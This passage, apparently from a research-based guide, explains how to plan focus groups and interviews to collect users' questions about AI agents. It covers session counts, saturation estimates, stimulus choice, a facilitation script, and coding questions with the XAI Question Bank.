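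Focus groups have a moderator, which most brainstorming groups in these experiments did not, and this may help a good deal. Offner and colleagues (1996) found that groups with a facilitator did about as well as people working alone. However, *Focus versus nominal group interviews* reports an experiment with actual focus groups of five, seven and ten people, who suggested ways to improve a service. Groups that followed a structured procedure, in which people interacted very little while thinking of ideas, produced significantly more suggestions than ordinary focus groups.

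Counting sessions instead of people changes the comparison. FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT* describes a trial in Durham, North Carolina, in which the organisation's researchers randomly assigned 350 African American men to focus groups or individual interviews. The 40 groups included 310 men, and the other 40 men were interviewed. When asked for the most common health problems in the community, the groups named 32 different problems in total and the interviewees 31. A group session was therefore about as productive as an interview, but it took nearly eight times as many people. There may be a limit to how many common health problems anyone can name, which would hide a difference between the methods. That limit seems much less likely to apply to questions about a piece of software.

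### What people do better together

These experiments all count ideas, but a design team needs more than a long list of them. Baillie points out in *Exchanging focus groups for individual interviews when collecting qualitative data* that interviews and focus groups produce different data. In an interview the researcher sets the agenda by asking questions, whereas in a focus group the data come from participants responding to each other.

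Putting company and college users in the same room is particularly useful for comparing vocabulary, such as the word "competencies" in the Skillsync sessions. They can work out on the spot what each of them means by it. A researcher who interviewed them separately might not notice the difference until much later, if at all.

Groups can also break a vague question into more specific ones. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave people 36 printed question-and-answer sheets about an algorithm that the Austrian employment agency had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. Thirty-one people worked with the sheets in eight groups, and 12 worked alone. One task was to work out whether Harald, a fictional job-seeker, could change the data stored about him. A member of one group thought he certainly could. Someone else asked which data, and they went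 through his age, sex, training and family duties. The first person then wondered what "change" meant, since Harald did not have to mention his bad knee at all. The group had now raised at least two questions, what Harald can correct and what he can leave out, and a system would need different information to answer each.

Schmude and colleagues tested how people use existing explanations and did not collect questions, so their results cannot show which setting would produce more questions, but they do show what each setting is good for. People working alone got about 3.2 of the four factual tasks right on average, compared with about 2.2 for people in groups. They often calculated Harald's exact score, which no group did, and they tended to ask for at least as many sheets as an entire group. But they said they missed hearing other people's views.

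One group argued about whether the data on job-seekers were "unalterable facts" or depended on how the system represented people. They did not reach agreement, which is useful to a designer because it suggests that some users will want to know where a fact came from, while others will want to know who decided that it should count. But disagreement can easily stay hidden. In a group of four retired people, all four voted to introduce the system, although one admitted to leaning towards no and another just wanted the group to reach a solution. A moderator who wrote down only the vote would have wrongly recorded a consensus.

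People may find it easier to disagree in writing. In the North Carolina study of online and in-person sessions, text-based focus groups were more likely to include a dissenting opinion than groups whose members could see each other. The researchers advise caution about this result because they made many comparisons.

It's less clear how groups affect what people will say about private matters. In the Durham trial, the researchers tracked ten sensitive topics, and men brought up every one more often in groups than in interviews. Mental illness, for instance, came up 15 times in the groups and 6 in the interviews. FHI 360 notes that earlier studies had found the opposite. Also, the interviewer was a white woman, and some of the men may have found it easier to talk to her with other Black men present.

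Interviews are therefore the better choice for a team that mainly wants a long list of questions. A focus group is worth running when several kinds of user share a system, when they use its terms differently, or when the team already has a list and wants people to argue over it. A survey is a good way to find out how common a question is. In Klünder's survey, one need came up 17 times. Such repetition made the survey inefficient at finding new needs, but it lets a team measure how common each one is.

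### Whom to invite and whom to keep apart

The people who operate an AI agent are often not the people it affects. With the Austrian algorithm, counsellors would have seen each job-seeker's score and could have overruled it if they gave a reason. A counsellor might ask how much work it takes to disagree with the system. The score could have influenced what support job-seekers received, so they have reason to ask whether they can correct their data or appeal. A team that invited only counsellors could easily miss the job-seekers' questions.

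Schmude and colleagues grouped participants by role: people who knew the field, such as job counsellors and trainers; job-seekers; and members of the public. All were novices in AI. To check this, the researchers asked them to rate their knowledge of algorithms and of AI separately, because someone who uses AI tools may claim to know a lot about AI but is unlikely to say the same about algorithms without a technical background. When recruiting, it's worth treating knowledge of the field and knowledge of AI separately, since an experienced job counsellor may know nothing about AI. Teams building for both novices and experts should invite both and record who is who, since Wachowiak and colleagues found that novices and experts ask robots different questions.

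People affected by a system can be hard to reach through the company that is building it. Schmude and colleagues worked with civil society organisations and an employment agency, which helped to choose and invite participants but could therefore influence who came. They paid participants 30 euros for a group session and 20 for an interview. With an open call, people decide for themselves whether to take part, and those who respond and stay to the end are probably the most motivated. Only about a fifth of those who started Klünder's survey were included in the results.

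Some evidence supports keeping experts and novices apart at first. Diehl and Stroebe describe an experiment in which Collaros and Anderson told the members of some groups that everyone else had done this kind of task before. These groups produced the fewest ideas, and their members felt more inhibited than people who had heard nothing about the others' experience. In one of Diehl and Stroebe's own experiments, students working alone had far fewer ideas if they thought that judges were listening or that psychology classes would watch the recording. Employees who expect their manager to watch the recording may well hold back too, so managers should have their own session and not watch the others.

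A group of similar people can still have a poor discussion. In the Austrian study, the two groups of job-seekers had the most trouble with the material. One participant said "I'm too stupid for that", and another said that everyone else had already said everything. The groups of counsellors and trainers who knew and trusted each other worked together much better. Participants who are likely to feel that the material is too hard for them may be better off starting with an individual interview, where nobody else can answer before them.

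The Skillsync plan was a sensible compromise because company and college users could each ask about their own part of the prototype before meeting to compare terms.

### How many sessions to hold

Researchers often say they stopped at saturation, when new sessions no longer added anything. *What about N?* reviewed 220 published focus-group studies and found that 183 did not explain their number of groups. Textbooks generally advise two to five groups per category of participant, but *What about N?* notes that they usually call this a rule of thumb.

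Hennink, Kaiser and Weber (2019), in *What Influences Saturation?*, tested the idea on ten focus groups with South Asian adults in Atlanta about preventing diabetes. Of the 50 themes they found, 60 per cent came up in the first group, 84 per cent within the first two and 94 per cent within the first four. No new themes appeared after the sixth. Understanding the themes fully took more groups, because younger men, older women and the other types of participant said different things about the same subject. They concluded that one group of each type was enough to identify the issues, a second gave a fuller understanding, and a third added little.

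Other estimates are similar. FHI 360's *Riddle me this* recommends three to six focus groups or six to twelve interviews for each type of participant. *How Many Interviews Does It Take to Assess A Project?* (2016), from NNLM, a network of American medical libraries, reports on a cost study in which Namey and colleagues needed two to four focus groups or eight interviews to find 80 per cent of the themes, and five groups or 16 interviews to find 90 per cent. Interviews cost 12 to 20 per cent less than focus groups, counting the interviewer's time, payments to participants and transcription. Some of this agreement may only reflect shared data, because both sets of figures seem to draw on the same 40 focus groups in Durham.

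A more serious limitation for this purpose is that these studies counted themes, which are much broader than questions. The Atlanta study counted "exercise barriers" as one theme, however many barriers people named. Four focus groups would probably reveal most of the kinds of question people have about an agent, but nowhere near all the questions. The percentages are also shares of what each study found, so they don't account for issues that nobody raised. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject attempts to use saturation to recommend a number of sessions.

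For budgeting, two focus groups or about eight interviews for each type of participant is a reasonable start. Covering operators, affected people and outside experts already takes six groups or 24 interviews, so it's worth checking that the types really differ before adding another. By the interview standard, Skillsync's ten company users would be enough, but its five college users would not quite be. The college users' sessions were also so small that the focus group standard hardly applies.

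### Estimating how many questions are still missing

Once the first session is over, the team can use its own data to judge whether it needs more. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which his colleague I. J. Good later published, gives the chance that the next observation will be something new:

chance that the next mention is new ≈ number of items mentioned exactly once ÷ total number of mentions

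If most questions have come up only once, there are probably many more that nobody has asked yet. The list is probably close to complete when most questions have come up several times.

Klünder's focus group made 20 mentions of 19 distinct needs in the open phase, so one need came up twice and the other 18 once. Dividing 18 by 20 gives about a 90 per cent chance that the next mention would have been of a new need. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single repeat. If two needs had come up twice, 16 of the 20 mentions would have been of needs that came up once, and the estimate would have been 80 per cent.

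The published totals for the other methods give only a range for the number of needs that came up exactly once. The interviews produced 103 mentions of 96 needs, so between 89 and 95 needs came up once, and an estimated 86 to 92 per cent of further mentions would have been new. For the survey, the estimate is 60 to 80 per cent, even after 188 people had answered. This makes the small overlap between the methods much less surprising.

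The estimate assumes that mentions are independent and come from the same pool, and a group conversation breaks the first assumption. Suppose someone asks how the program calculates annual leave. A colleague who was about to ask the same thing will probably just nod. The transcript then contains one mention instead of two, and the estimate comes out too high. Klünder advises moderators to encourage people to build on earlier answers instead of repeating them, which is good for the discussion but removes repeats that the estimate needs.

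Conversation can also make the estimate too low. If the question about leave starts a long discussion and people keep coming back to it, the repeats make the list look more complete than it is, and someone with a question about sick pay may never ask it.

The category list breaks the second assumption because it changes what people are thinking about. By the end of the session, the same focus group had made 28 mentions of 27 distinct needs, and the estimate had risen to 26 out of 28, or 93 per cent. More data from the same pool would normally lower the estimate.

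*Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online* explains that analysts usually treat the whole group as one observation because its members' responses are not independent. A study with two or three groups then has only two or three observations. A simpler solution is to have participants write down their own questions before anyone speaks, which also avoids the waiting that Diehl and Stroebe found so harmful. The team can then count how many people wrote each question and base the estimate on those counts. Questions that come up later in the discussion still belong in the question set, but not in the estimate.

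## Preparing the material and running the session

Participants need something to ask about, so researchers show them a stimulus, which may be a prototype, a video, a written scenario or a log of an agent's actions. The choice of stimulus affects which questions participants are likely to think of.

### Choosing what to show

| Stimulus | Questions it invites | Questions it tends to suppress |
|---|---|---|
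| Live prototype | What the agent failed to do, and how the user's own settings and habits affect it | Rare events that happened not to occur |
| Recorded behaviour | Why the agent took a step that everyone could see | Things it left undone, and anything a viewer would have to try out |
| Written scenario | What an agent that does not exist yet would do, and what it may do | Practical problems that the writer did not think of |
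| Real outputs, including errors | Why the result looks like this, and how to get a better one | How the agent behaves over days or weeks |
| A person secretly playing the agent | Follow-up questions, and reactions to mistakes the researchers have planned | Details of abilities the "agent" has already summarised |

The table draws on findings about very different agents and on some judgement, so it is more useful for planning a session than for predicting what people will ask.

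The best evidence on live prototypes comes from *Co-Designing with Users the Explanations for a Proactive Auto-Response Messaging Agent* (Jain, Farzan and Lee, 2023). The agent was a phone app that answered incoming messages when it predicted that its user was unavailable, and gave a reason such as a noisy room. Fourteen people used it for two weeks. The app only collected data in the first week and began replying in the second. A notification at 9 pm invited participants to note anything unclear. They then met online in pairs for 90-minute sessions. Each pair had an hour to design how the agent would explain why it had sent a reply and why it had shared certain information.

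Participants were often curious about things the agent had not done. One had labelled their workplace in the app and could not understand why the agent sent no replies while they were at work. They later called its request for their location "kind of shady". Someone watching a short video would not have expected a reply, so they would not have noticed that it was missing. The researchers may have partly invited these questions, because their results section says the first task was about why the agent "did or did not" reply.

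A recording is easier to control than a live agent because every group sees the same events and the facilitator can pause it at a chosen moment. Wachowiak and colleagues could show household robots to 100 people this way. But viewers can't test a guess about the agent, as two of Jain and colleagues' participants did when they changed the app's settings to see whether it would reply more often.

Written scenarios suit agents that nobody has used. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a study that used short written situations, called vignettes, in which participants imagined training a futuristic personal assistant. The drawback is that the writer's choice of facts shapes what participants ask. Mentioning medical records will prompt questions about them, and participants won't ask about an obstacle that the vignette leaves out.

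In *Co-designing Explainable Robots*, Gebellí, Ros and colleagues describe designing a robot to help staff in the geriatric unit of a care centre. Researchers operated a simple prototype remotely on the ward for four hours a day over seven days, covering morning, afternoon and night shifts. Staff had expected deliveries to be useful, but when they tried them, they found that most patients could not reach the robot, and that entering a destination and waiting took longer than carrying the item themselves. A scenario could easily have missed these problems. After a role-playing workshop, the team and staff settled on a robot that would patrol the rooms and raise an alarm if a patient had fallen.

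The team then drew up a table of 37 situations that might confuse nursing staff. In one, the robot raises a fall alarm for somebody sitting in a chair, and the table lists the questions "What did the robot detect?" and "Why did the robot think it was on the floor?" The researchers wrote these questions themselves, drawing on what they had seen on the ward, so the table is a good example of how to prepare for a session but not a set of questions elicited from staff. Staff then tested the most critical situations with the prototype and suggested changes, such as showing the location of the alarm in the phone notification. Gebellí and colleagues do not say how many staff took part. An earlier version of the work, *Participatory design for explainable robots* (Gebellí Guinjoan, Ros and Garrell, 2024), recommends a separate session with users about behaviour they find unclear, which would be the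 natural place to collect their own questions.

Real outputs can make a scenario more convincing. *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) describes nine online workshops with 43 people, mostly software engineers and data scientists. Each workshop had three to six participants and lasted 60 to 70 minutes. Participants read about a fictional engineer whose team was starting to use an AI system that writes code, and saw code that real models had produced. They repeatedly asked whether the examples reflected what the AI could really do. In the workshops on translating code between languages, the facilitator pointed out a subtle bug in the output.

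Sun and colleagues found that why-questions usually followed a surprising or suspicious output, so a team that shows only successful results will probably hear fewer of them. The team should also check the material for unplanned mistakes. One mock-up in the paper shows a function that is supposed to count prime numbers, but the code only tests whether a single number is prime.

A person can also secretly play the agent through a chat window, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Jentzsch, Höhn and Hochgeschwender, in *Conversational Interfaces for Explainable AI*, asked seven academics to chat for 15 to 20 minutes with what they believed was a service robot and to find out what it could do. Of their 96 questions, 68 were about the robot in general, 13 about its past, 14 about what it was doing or perceiving at the time, and only one about its plans. The instructions probably explain much of this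 pattern, since people trying to find out what a robot can do have little reason to ask about its plans. But the hidden person's answers mattered too. After that person said the robot could welcome people, patrol the building and escort visitors, nobody asked about lower-level abilities such as moving its arms. A facilitator who begins by describing the agent's features could easily have the same effect.

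### Wording the invitation

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) sets out a four-step process that begins with collecting questions. The team tried it on a system that would predict which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. They interviewed nine doctors and research nurses one at a time, for 45 to 60 minutes each, without a prototype. Participants spent the first half of the interview describing how they assess risk now, and then imagined how AI could help. They had more or less described the system themselves before the interviewer asked for their questions.

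The interviewer used three prompts. One was "what do you want to understand about it?" Another asked what participants would want answered when they looked at a prediction for a patient. The last asked what else they would need to know to trust the system or feel comfortable using it. In response, participants asked 54 questions, between 3 and 12 each.

The participant who asked 12 questions had a lot of experience with AI. She began with the patient's risk and how to reduce it, and asked about the algorithm and its training data only after the interviewer asked what would make her comfortable. She is only one person, but her interview suggests that a single prompt won't draw out questions on every topic. Five of the nine participants asked about training data, although nobody had mentioned it when describing the system's tasks.

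The interviewers also asked why participants wanted to know something and what a good answer would tell them. This was useful because people asked the same kind of question for different reasons. Someone who asked why a patient was at high risk might want to learn something new about the patient, choose the next step in their care, decide whether the case deserved more time, or judge whether to believe the prediction. A list of risk factors could help someone learn about the patient without helping them judge whether to believe the prediction.

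Prompts can also push people towards one kind of question. All nine clinicians asked why-questions, but in the coding workshops these were only the seventh most common of 11 categories, behind questions about what the AI could take as input and what it could produce. The two fields differ, but so did the prompts. The clinicians had to imagine looking at one prediction for one patient. In the coding workshops, Sun and colleagues asked "what does Alex want to know?" and then what Alex would ask about the model, which naturally leads to questions about the model in general. A team that wants to learn what people ask about individual decisions should base its prompt on a specific one.

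### A script for 90 minutes

This script is for four to six participants, a facilitator and a note-taker. The seven minutes of silent writing, the grouping and the voting come from Sun and colleagues, and the follow-up questions come from Liao and colleagues.

| Minutes | Step | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Welcome | "We'd like to know what you would ask about this agent. We aren't testing you, and you won't hurt anyone's feelings." |
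| 5–12 | Current practice | "How do you do this job now? When somebody else does it for you, what do you check?" |
| 12–20 | Stimulus | "I'll show you what the agent did. Please don't comment yet. I'll answer questions at the end." |
| 20–27 | Private writing | "Write down anything you'd want to know about what it did, didn't do or might do next, one question per note. If something bothers you but isn't a question, write that too. It's fine to stop when you run out." |
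| 27–42 | Sharing and grouping | "Read out one note each, and we'll keep going round. If somebody has already asked yours, read it anyway. Which ones belong together?" |
| 42–62 | Probing | "Why would you ask this? What do you think happened? What would a good answer tell you? What would you do next?" |
| 62–70 | Category list | "These are subjects people have raised about other agents. Do they remind you of anything you'd want to know? Use the yellow notes this time." |
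| 70–80 | Vote | "On your own, choose up to three groups of questions that matter most to you. Then we'll compare and talk about why." |
| 80–90 | Answers | "Here's what the agent really did. Does that raise any new questions?" |

Participants write privately first because, as the brainstorming experiments showed, people lose ideas while they wait to speak. They can stop when they run out of questions, since someone who has to fill a quota will invent them. Reading out duplicates may feel slow, but the team needs the repeats to estimate how many questions are still missing.

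If five people write four notes each and a good follow-up takes three minutes, the facilitator can probe only about seven of the twenty notes in twenty minutes. They should choose at least one from each person, then any that are ambiguous or would require the agent to store something new. For the rest, participants can finish the sentence "I'd want to know this so that I could…" on the back of each note while the group is sorting.

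The category list comes late because Klünder's interviewees named more needs when they answered an open question before seeing one. Nine subjects are plenty for eight minutes:

- what the agent can and can't do
- what information it used
- why it chose one option over another
- what it left undone
- what it changed
- how sure it was
- what happens when something fails
- who can see the data
- how to stop or correct it

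Liao and colleagues suggest using their question bank as a checklist when a team has few users to talk to. It contains 50 questions, which is too many to read at this point in a session. It also mainly concerns systems that make predictions for people to act on. In the coding workshops, Sun and colleagues found four kinds of question that were not prominent in that earlier work, about input, control, limitations, and the system's requirements and impact. A team that relies on an old list should therefore leave room for subjects that aren't on it.

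The note-taker should mark when each question came up and what was on the screen. Yellow notes make this easy for questions that come up with the category list. Without these marks, nobody can later tell which questions people asked unprompted and which the list suggested. Questions asked during the welcome or the discussion of current practice also count, and Liao and colleagues included such questions in their data.

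It's a good idea to try the script on two people first. Jain and colleagues began with three design tasks and a strict 25-minute limit on each. In the pilot, the interruptions broke people's train of thought and made them watch the clock, so they dropped the limit and only reminded later pairs of the time if they spent more than 40 minutes on the first task. They also removed a task about data collection because the pilot pair had discussed privacy without it. In the script above, the writing periods can have strict time limits, but the move from sharing to probing should be flexible.

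### How much the facilitator should do

In Jain and colleagues' study, the researcher switched off their camera and microphone after a tutorial on the online whiteboard, but stayed available for questions. This was meant to stop participants from being polite about the agent or adopting the researcher's ideas. Participants worked in pairs because the researchers wanted more than one viewpoint without the risk that a larger group would silence someone. On average, participants gave 4.64 out of 5 to the statement that working with their partner had improved their designs.

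But nobody was there to correct mistakes. One participant mistakenly thought the app read the content of messages, and another mistakenly thought it used the camera to measure light. A third wrongly guessed that the agent skipped some contacts, and proposed a setting for replying to every third or fifth one. If a team had recorded only the proposal, it might have built a control for something the agent never did. Asking "What do you think happened?" brings out the guess, and the note-taker should write it next to the participant's question.

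The facilitator should usually wait until the last ten minutes to correct a wrong guess. The guess shows what the agent needs to explain, and correcting it early can end a line of questioning that other people share. But if the whole group starts building on a mistake, the facilitator can say, "Let's suppose that isn't how it works. What would you ask then?"

Developers who attend the session will find it hard not to answer participants' questions, so it's better for them to watch the recording, with the participants' permission, or to join at the end to give answers. Participants may need time before they speak freely. The nursing staff who worked with Gebellí and colleagues shared all their ideas only after several days of collaboration. A single session can't reproduce that, although visiting the workplace beforehand may help.

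### Signs of trouble

The facilitator can easily spot a dominant speaker when the others start saying "same as hers" or look at one person before answering. The facilitator can then say, "I'd like one from everybody before we go back to anyone," and begin with the person who has spoken least. If that doesn't work, they can split the group into pairs for the probing. Even if neither works, the private notes will record what the quieter people thought before the discussion started.

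When participants ask only about buttons and labels, it is usually because they have been looking at an interface, as in the Skillsync sessions. The facilitator can fix this by taking the screen away and describing a consequence, such as "You come back an hour later and the booking is for the wrong day. What do you want to know?" The interface questions are still worth keeping, since they may show that a label needs changing.

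Leading examples are harder to notice because they make a session look productive. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports a study in which 61 people could type anything they liked to an assistant that explained loan predictions. The researchers also supplied five hint questions, and about 40 per cent of the 1,946 queries were based on them. The hints were meant to trigger explanations, so some people were probably using them as shortcuts. Even so, a facilitator who reads out sample questions should expect something similar. If participants need an example, the facilitator can give one about a completely different product, such as "Why is the washing machine still locked?" When several notes repeat the facilitator's wording, the note-taker should mark them.

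Novices who write very little may still have plenty to ask. Sun and colleagues noticed that less experienced participants generally asked fewer questions, and suggest that they may find it harder to recognise or express what they need to know. Liao and colleagues also found that experience with AI affected the number and range of questions people asked. Asking "Any questions?" won't help novices much. "Tell me what you think it did, step by step" is easier to answer, because gaps in the account become questions. "If a colleague had done this for you, what would you ask them?" is another good prompt. Someone who still says nothing may prefer to talk one-to-one afterwards.

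### Preparing a session on an agent that works out of sight

A language-model agent may search websites, fill in forms, edit files and send messages for twenty minutes while its user does something else. No published focus-group study appears to have directly collected people's questions about such agents. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of people building systems in which several agents work together, lists co-design with users as future research. For now, a team has to plan its session from interviews, surveys and usability studies, which show what people miss or say they want but not how they would phrase it as a question.

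Showing the whole log would be a mistake. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) asked 31 people who were new to agents to think aloud while using two commercial ones, Operator and Manus. Some wanted only the finished result and others wanted regular updates, but both groups found the logs hard to read because dense, uniform text made the important steps difficult to find. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, likewise warns that people will ignore logs that are too detailed.

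*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) provides a good checklist for choosing an extract. The researchers reviewed 11 agents that operate software on a user's behalf, interviewed eight practitioners and arrived at 21 design considerations. Six concern explaining the agent's activities: where it is acting, what it is doing, why, what it will do next, its overall plan, and whether it is still running. The researchers tested the list in 90-minute sessions with 20 users, who gave six shopping or holiday-rental tasks to an "agent" that was really a researcher. Some of the tasks were ambiguous, went wrong or carried high risks. Participants were told about the deception at the end.

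The researchers found no new kinds of consideration in 612 coded quotations, but they sorted the quotations using the list they were testing, so this is limited evidence that the list is complete. Only three quotations concerned the safety of users' requests, such as whether the agent should refuse one. A team that needs to hear about a subject like this can't count on participants raising it unprompted, even when the tasks include high risks.

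Suppose a manager asks an agent to book a restaurant for a team lunch and invite everyone. The agent reads the manager's whole calendar to find a date. The booking form for its first choice fails twice, so the agent books a different restaurant. It saves a list of colleagues' dietary needs in a shared folder, then sends the invitations. The research team can show this run in three five-minute rounds, each ending with private writing, to fill the 15 minutes that the script allows for the stimulus and writing.

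| Round | What participants see | What the team can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The restaurant's confirmation and the invitation | What people ask when they see only what a busy user would see |
| Timeline | About eight plain lines, including the failed form, the saved file and the calendar access, with nothing highlighted | Which problems people notice for themselves |
| Highlights | The same timeline with those three lines marked and briefly explained | What people ask once they know |

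If participants ask a question only in the last round, users may never ask it because they won't know that anything happened. The agent will need to report such events without being asked. An ordinary session would not separate these questions from the ones users would ask unprompted.

The material should include failures, because people may not recognise them. Fourteen of the 31 people Shome and colleagues observed ran into at least one error, such as a website blocking the agent, and many did not realise that anything had gone wrong. The agent, Operator, often just froze, and people blamed the website, their own computer or themselves. The interviewers asked participants what they thought was happening and what they expected next, without explaining the errors. Both questions work just as well in a focus group.

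The material should also show side effects, meaning anything the agent created, changed or sent along the way. In *Assistant or Actor?*, nearly everyone was dissatisfied with one task because the agent had sent an email without showing it to them first. The study recommends telling users whenever an agent creates, changes or opens files beyond the task, even when little is at stake.

The timeline should separate what the agent was allowed to open from what it did open. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 57.9 per cent of survey respondents wanted lasting information or an audit log, 56.1 per cent wanted finer control over permissions or resources, and 45.8 per cent wanted to see what the agent had accessed. These figures justify covering permissions, but a survey about permissions is likely to make people want more information about them. In a session, the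 team will learn more by asking "Which of these did you expect it to open?" than "Would you like to see what it opened?"

One failure, one side effect and one unexpected use of a permission are enough in a run that otherwise goes well. Sun and colleagues warn that the choice of example can sway the discussion. A run full of disasters would prompt questions about little else. Even with only one failure in the run, the number of questions about failure will partly reflect the team's decision to include it.

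Builders need a different extract. Naik and colleagues interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built such systems and used them at work. One wanted to know what information the agents had fetched and why, how they had picked a tool, and what they had said to each other. Another said that developers need detail to find bugs, while users need a clear account of how the system works and its pros and cons. For builders, the team can add the tool calls and the messages in which one agent handed work to another. For everyone else, a line such as "The search agent passed three restaurants to the booking agent" is enough to find out whether they care about the handover. Sundar (2026) argues in *Less Interaction But More Explanation* that agents should explain their actions, their uncertainty and their coordination, and that users should be able to choose which of these explanations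 they see and when. During the probing, the facilitator can test this by asking whether people would want an explanation before the agent acts, while it works, or only when they ask for one.

Many agents also produce a written account of their reasoning, which should stay out of the first three rounds. Someone who reads "I chose this restaurant because it is close to the office" is unlikely to ask why the agent chose it, even though a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it produced its output (*Interpreting Agentic Systems*, 2026). If the team wants reactions to this text, it can show a few lines during the probing, label them as the agent's own account, and ask, "What would you need to see to believe this?"

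## Turning transcripts into a classified set of questions

Before a team can rank the questions in a session's recording, transcript and notes, it has to decide what counts as a question and which questions are the same. These decisions change the totals, as the Skillsync team's counts of 52 and 62 show. A team should write down its rules before it starts and publish them with its results.

### From the transcript to a list

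In this invented transcript, four people discuss the agent that booked a team lunch. They first see only the result, then the timeline of what the agent did.

| Line | Time | On screen | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:10 | Result | Ana | "Why did it pick that restaurant?" |
| 2 | 14:25 | Result | Ben | "Yeah, how come we're going there?" |
| 3 | 19:05 | Timeline | Carla | "Why didn't it phone the first place when the form broke?" |
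| 4 | 19:20 | Timeline | Ana | "Hang on, it went through my whole calendar." |
| 5 | 19:40 | Timeline | Dev | "Could it send me the menu?" |
| 6 | 19:55 | Timeline | Ben | "Can it tell who's vegetarian?" |
| 7 | 20:10 | Timeline | Carla | "And who can open that?" |
| 8 | 20:30 | Timeline | Dev | "Is it going to chase people who don't reply?" |

The first step is to mark everything in the transcript and notes that might be a question, without sorting it yet. Question marks are a poor guide. Line 4 has no question mark, but it is more useful than line 5, which has one, for working out what the agent needs to explain. Two people should mark the first session separately and compare results, because a question that nobody marks is left out of the rest of the study.

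Line 4 is a puzzled remark. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, used only unprompted remarks and actions. They had 12 art historians think aloud for about 25 minutes while using an image-search tool for their own research, and did not encourage them to talk about explanations. The researchers then looked for explanation needs in what the participants said and in relevant on-screen actions that the participants didn't comment on.

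Leaving such remarks out would favour people who state their questions clearly, but if the team counts them, the analyst may invent the question. Ana may want to know why the agent read the whole calendar or what it kept. She may also simply object, in which case an explanation won't help. A reasonable rule is to count a remark only if the speaker's own words, at the time or in the follow-up, show what they wanted to know. The team should label these questions "implied" and report its totals with and without them.

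Commands phrased as questions should be removed from the set. Wachowiak and colleagues removed 144 of the 2,037 questions they collected about household robots, or 7 per cent. Most were commands such as "Could you clean the fridge?", and the rest were unintelligible or jokes. They kept "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" as a question about the robot's abilities, so the distinction is a fine one. It helps to ask whether an answer in words would satisfy the speaker. In line 5, Dev wants the menu, and "yes, it could" wouldn't provide it, so the line goes on a separate list of requested features.

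The next step is to merge duplicates. Liao and colleagues grouped questions that had the same intent but different wording. For example, they treated "how was the data created" and "where did the data come from" as one question about the source of the data, but kept "what is the sample size" separate. For an agent, two questions are the same if one answer would satisfy both people who asked. Lines 1 and 2 pass this test. Line 3 is also about the choice of restaurant, but it stays separate because the agent needs a record of something it didn't do to answer it.

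The team gives each merged question a plain wording and lists the original wordings and speakers underneath. This lets the team undo a bad merge, and developers will need the variants to test whether the agent recognises the question. The team should also record both how many people asked the question and how many times it came up, because one persistent person can make a question look popular.

Each question also needs its context. Line 7 makes no sense without the timeline, which had just shown the agent saving a list of dietary needs in a shared folder. Wachowiak and colleagues kept every question linked to the video or text that prompted it. One of their questions, "What about the bathroom floors?", makes sense only to someone who knows that the robot had reported mopping the kitchen floor. With each question, the team should record the exact words, the speaker and their role, the time,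 what was on screen, and whether the facilitator had already shown the category list.

### Ready-made categories or new ones

The team can sort its questions into existing categories (deductive coding) or build its own from the data (inductive coding). Existing categories are quicker to use, allow comparison with other studies and show which subjects nobody raised. But analysts who use them tend to force unusual questions into the nearest category.

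Wachowiak and colleagues built their own categories because existing schemes didn't capture the variety of their questions. One researcher labelled each question in terms close to its content, gradually merged related labels into broader categories, and then rechecked every question against the final definitions. This method produces a scheme that fits the data, but it is slow and depends heavily on one person's judgement.

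Sipos and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used the 49 questions they found in the XAI Question Bank as codes and put everything else under "new question". In each of four rounds, three people independently coded the same two to four recordings, then discussed every assignment until they agreed. When they agreed that a question was new, they defined it and used it as a code in the next round.

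A team designing a single system should probably do the same, except for the last step, in which Sipos and colleagues dropped new questions that were relevant only to the image-search tool. Dropping them makes sense for a general question bank, but a team designing that tool would need those questions most.

### The XAI Question Bank

Liao and colleagues started their 2020 question bank from existing algorithms rather than from users. They listed the kinds of explanation that algorithms could produce and matched them to questions, drawing on Lim and Dey's older set of question types. They added questions about a system's data, output and performance, which made nine categories, and then used their interviews with IBM designers to find out what was missing.

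The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Of the other 46, the researchers discarded 22 that didn't apply to AI products in general, such as "what is the summary of the article?" They grouped the remaining 24 into five more forms of question under "Others".

The table summarises the bank, using category definitions from Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*. The examples are invented and concern a tool that predicts whether deliveries will be late.

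| Category | What people want to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data the system learned from, its source, sample size, biases and gaps | "Did it learn from any winter deliveries?" |
| Output | What the system produces, what it can do, how to use the result and how it affects other parts of the system | "Does 'late' mean an hour or a day?" |
| Performance | How reliable it is, what mistakes it makes and whether it is good enough for a purpose | "How often is it wrong about imports?" |
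| How | Its general logic, the features it considers and the kind of algorithm | "Does it look at traffic?" |
| Why | The reason for a particular prediction | "Why will this order be late?" |
| Why not | Why a prediction differs from what they expected or wanted | "Why isn't this one on time, like last week's?" |
| What if | How the prediction would change if the input changed | "What if we sent it by rail?" |
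| How to be that | What to change to get a different prediction | "When must it leave to arrive on time?" |
| How to still be this | What can change without altering the prediction | "This one's on time. How long can we delay it?" |
| Others | How the system changes or could improve, why it uses certain data, what terms mean and what happened to other users | "What does 'confidence' mean here?" |

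The bank is a good starting point, but its questions came from algorithms and from designers at one company, so it isn't evidence that users want answers to all of them. The wording also makes some questions hard to tell apart. Sipos and colleagues often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" They recommend that a team agree on what each question means for its own system before using the bank.

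They also added 11 questions of their own:

- Two concern the interface: what the system can do with the user's material, and what a particular button does.
- Two concern settings: how a setting affects the system, and what would happen if the user changed it.
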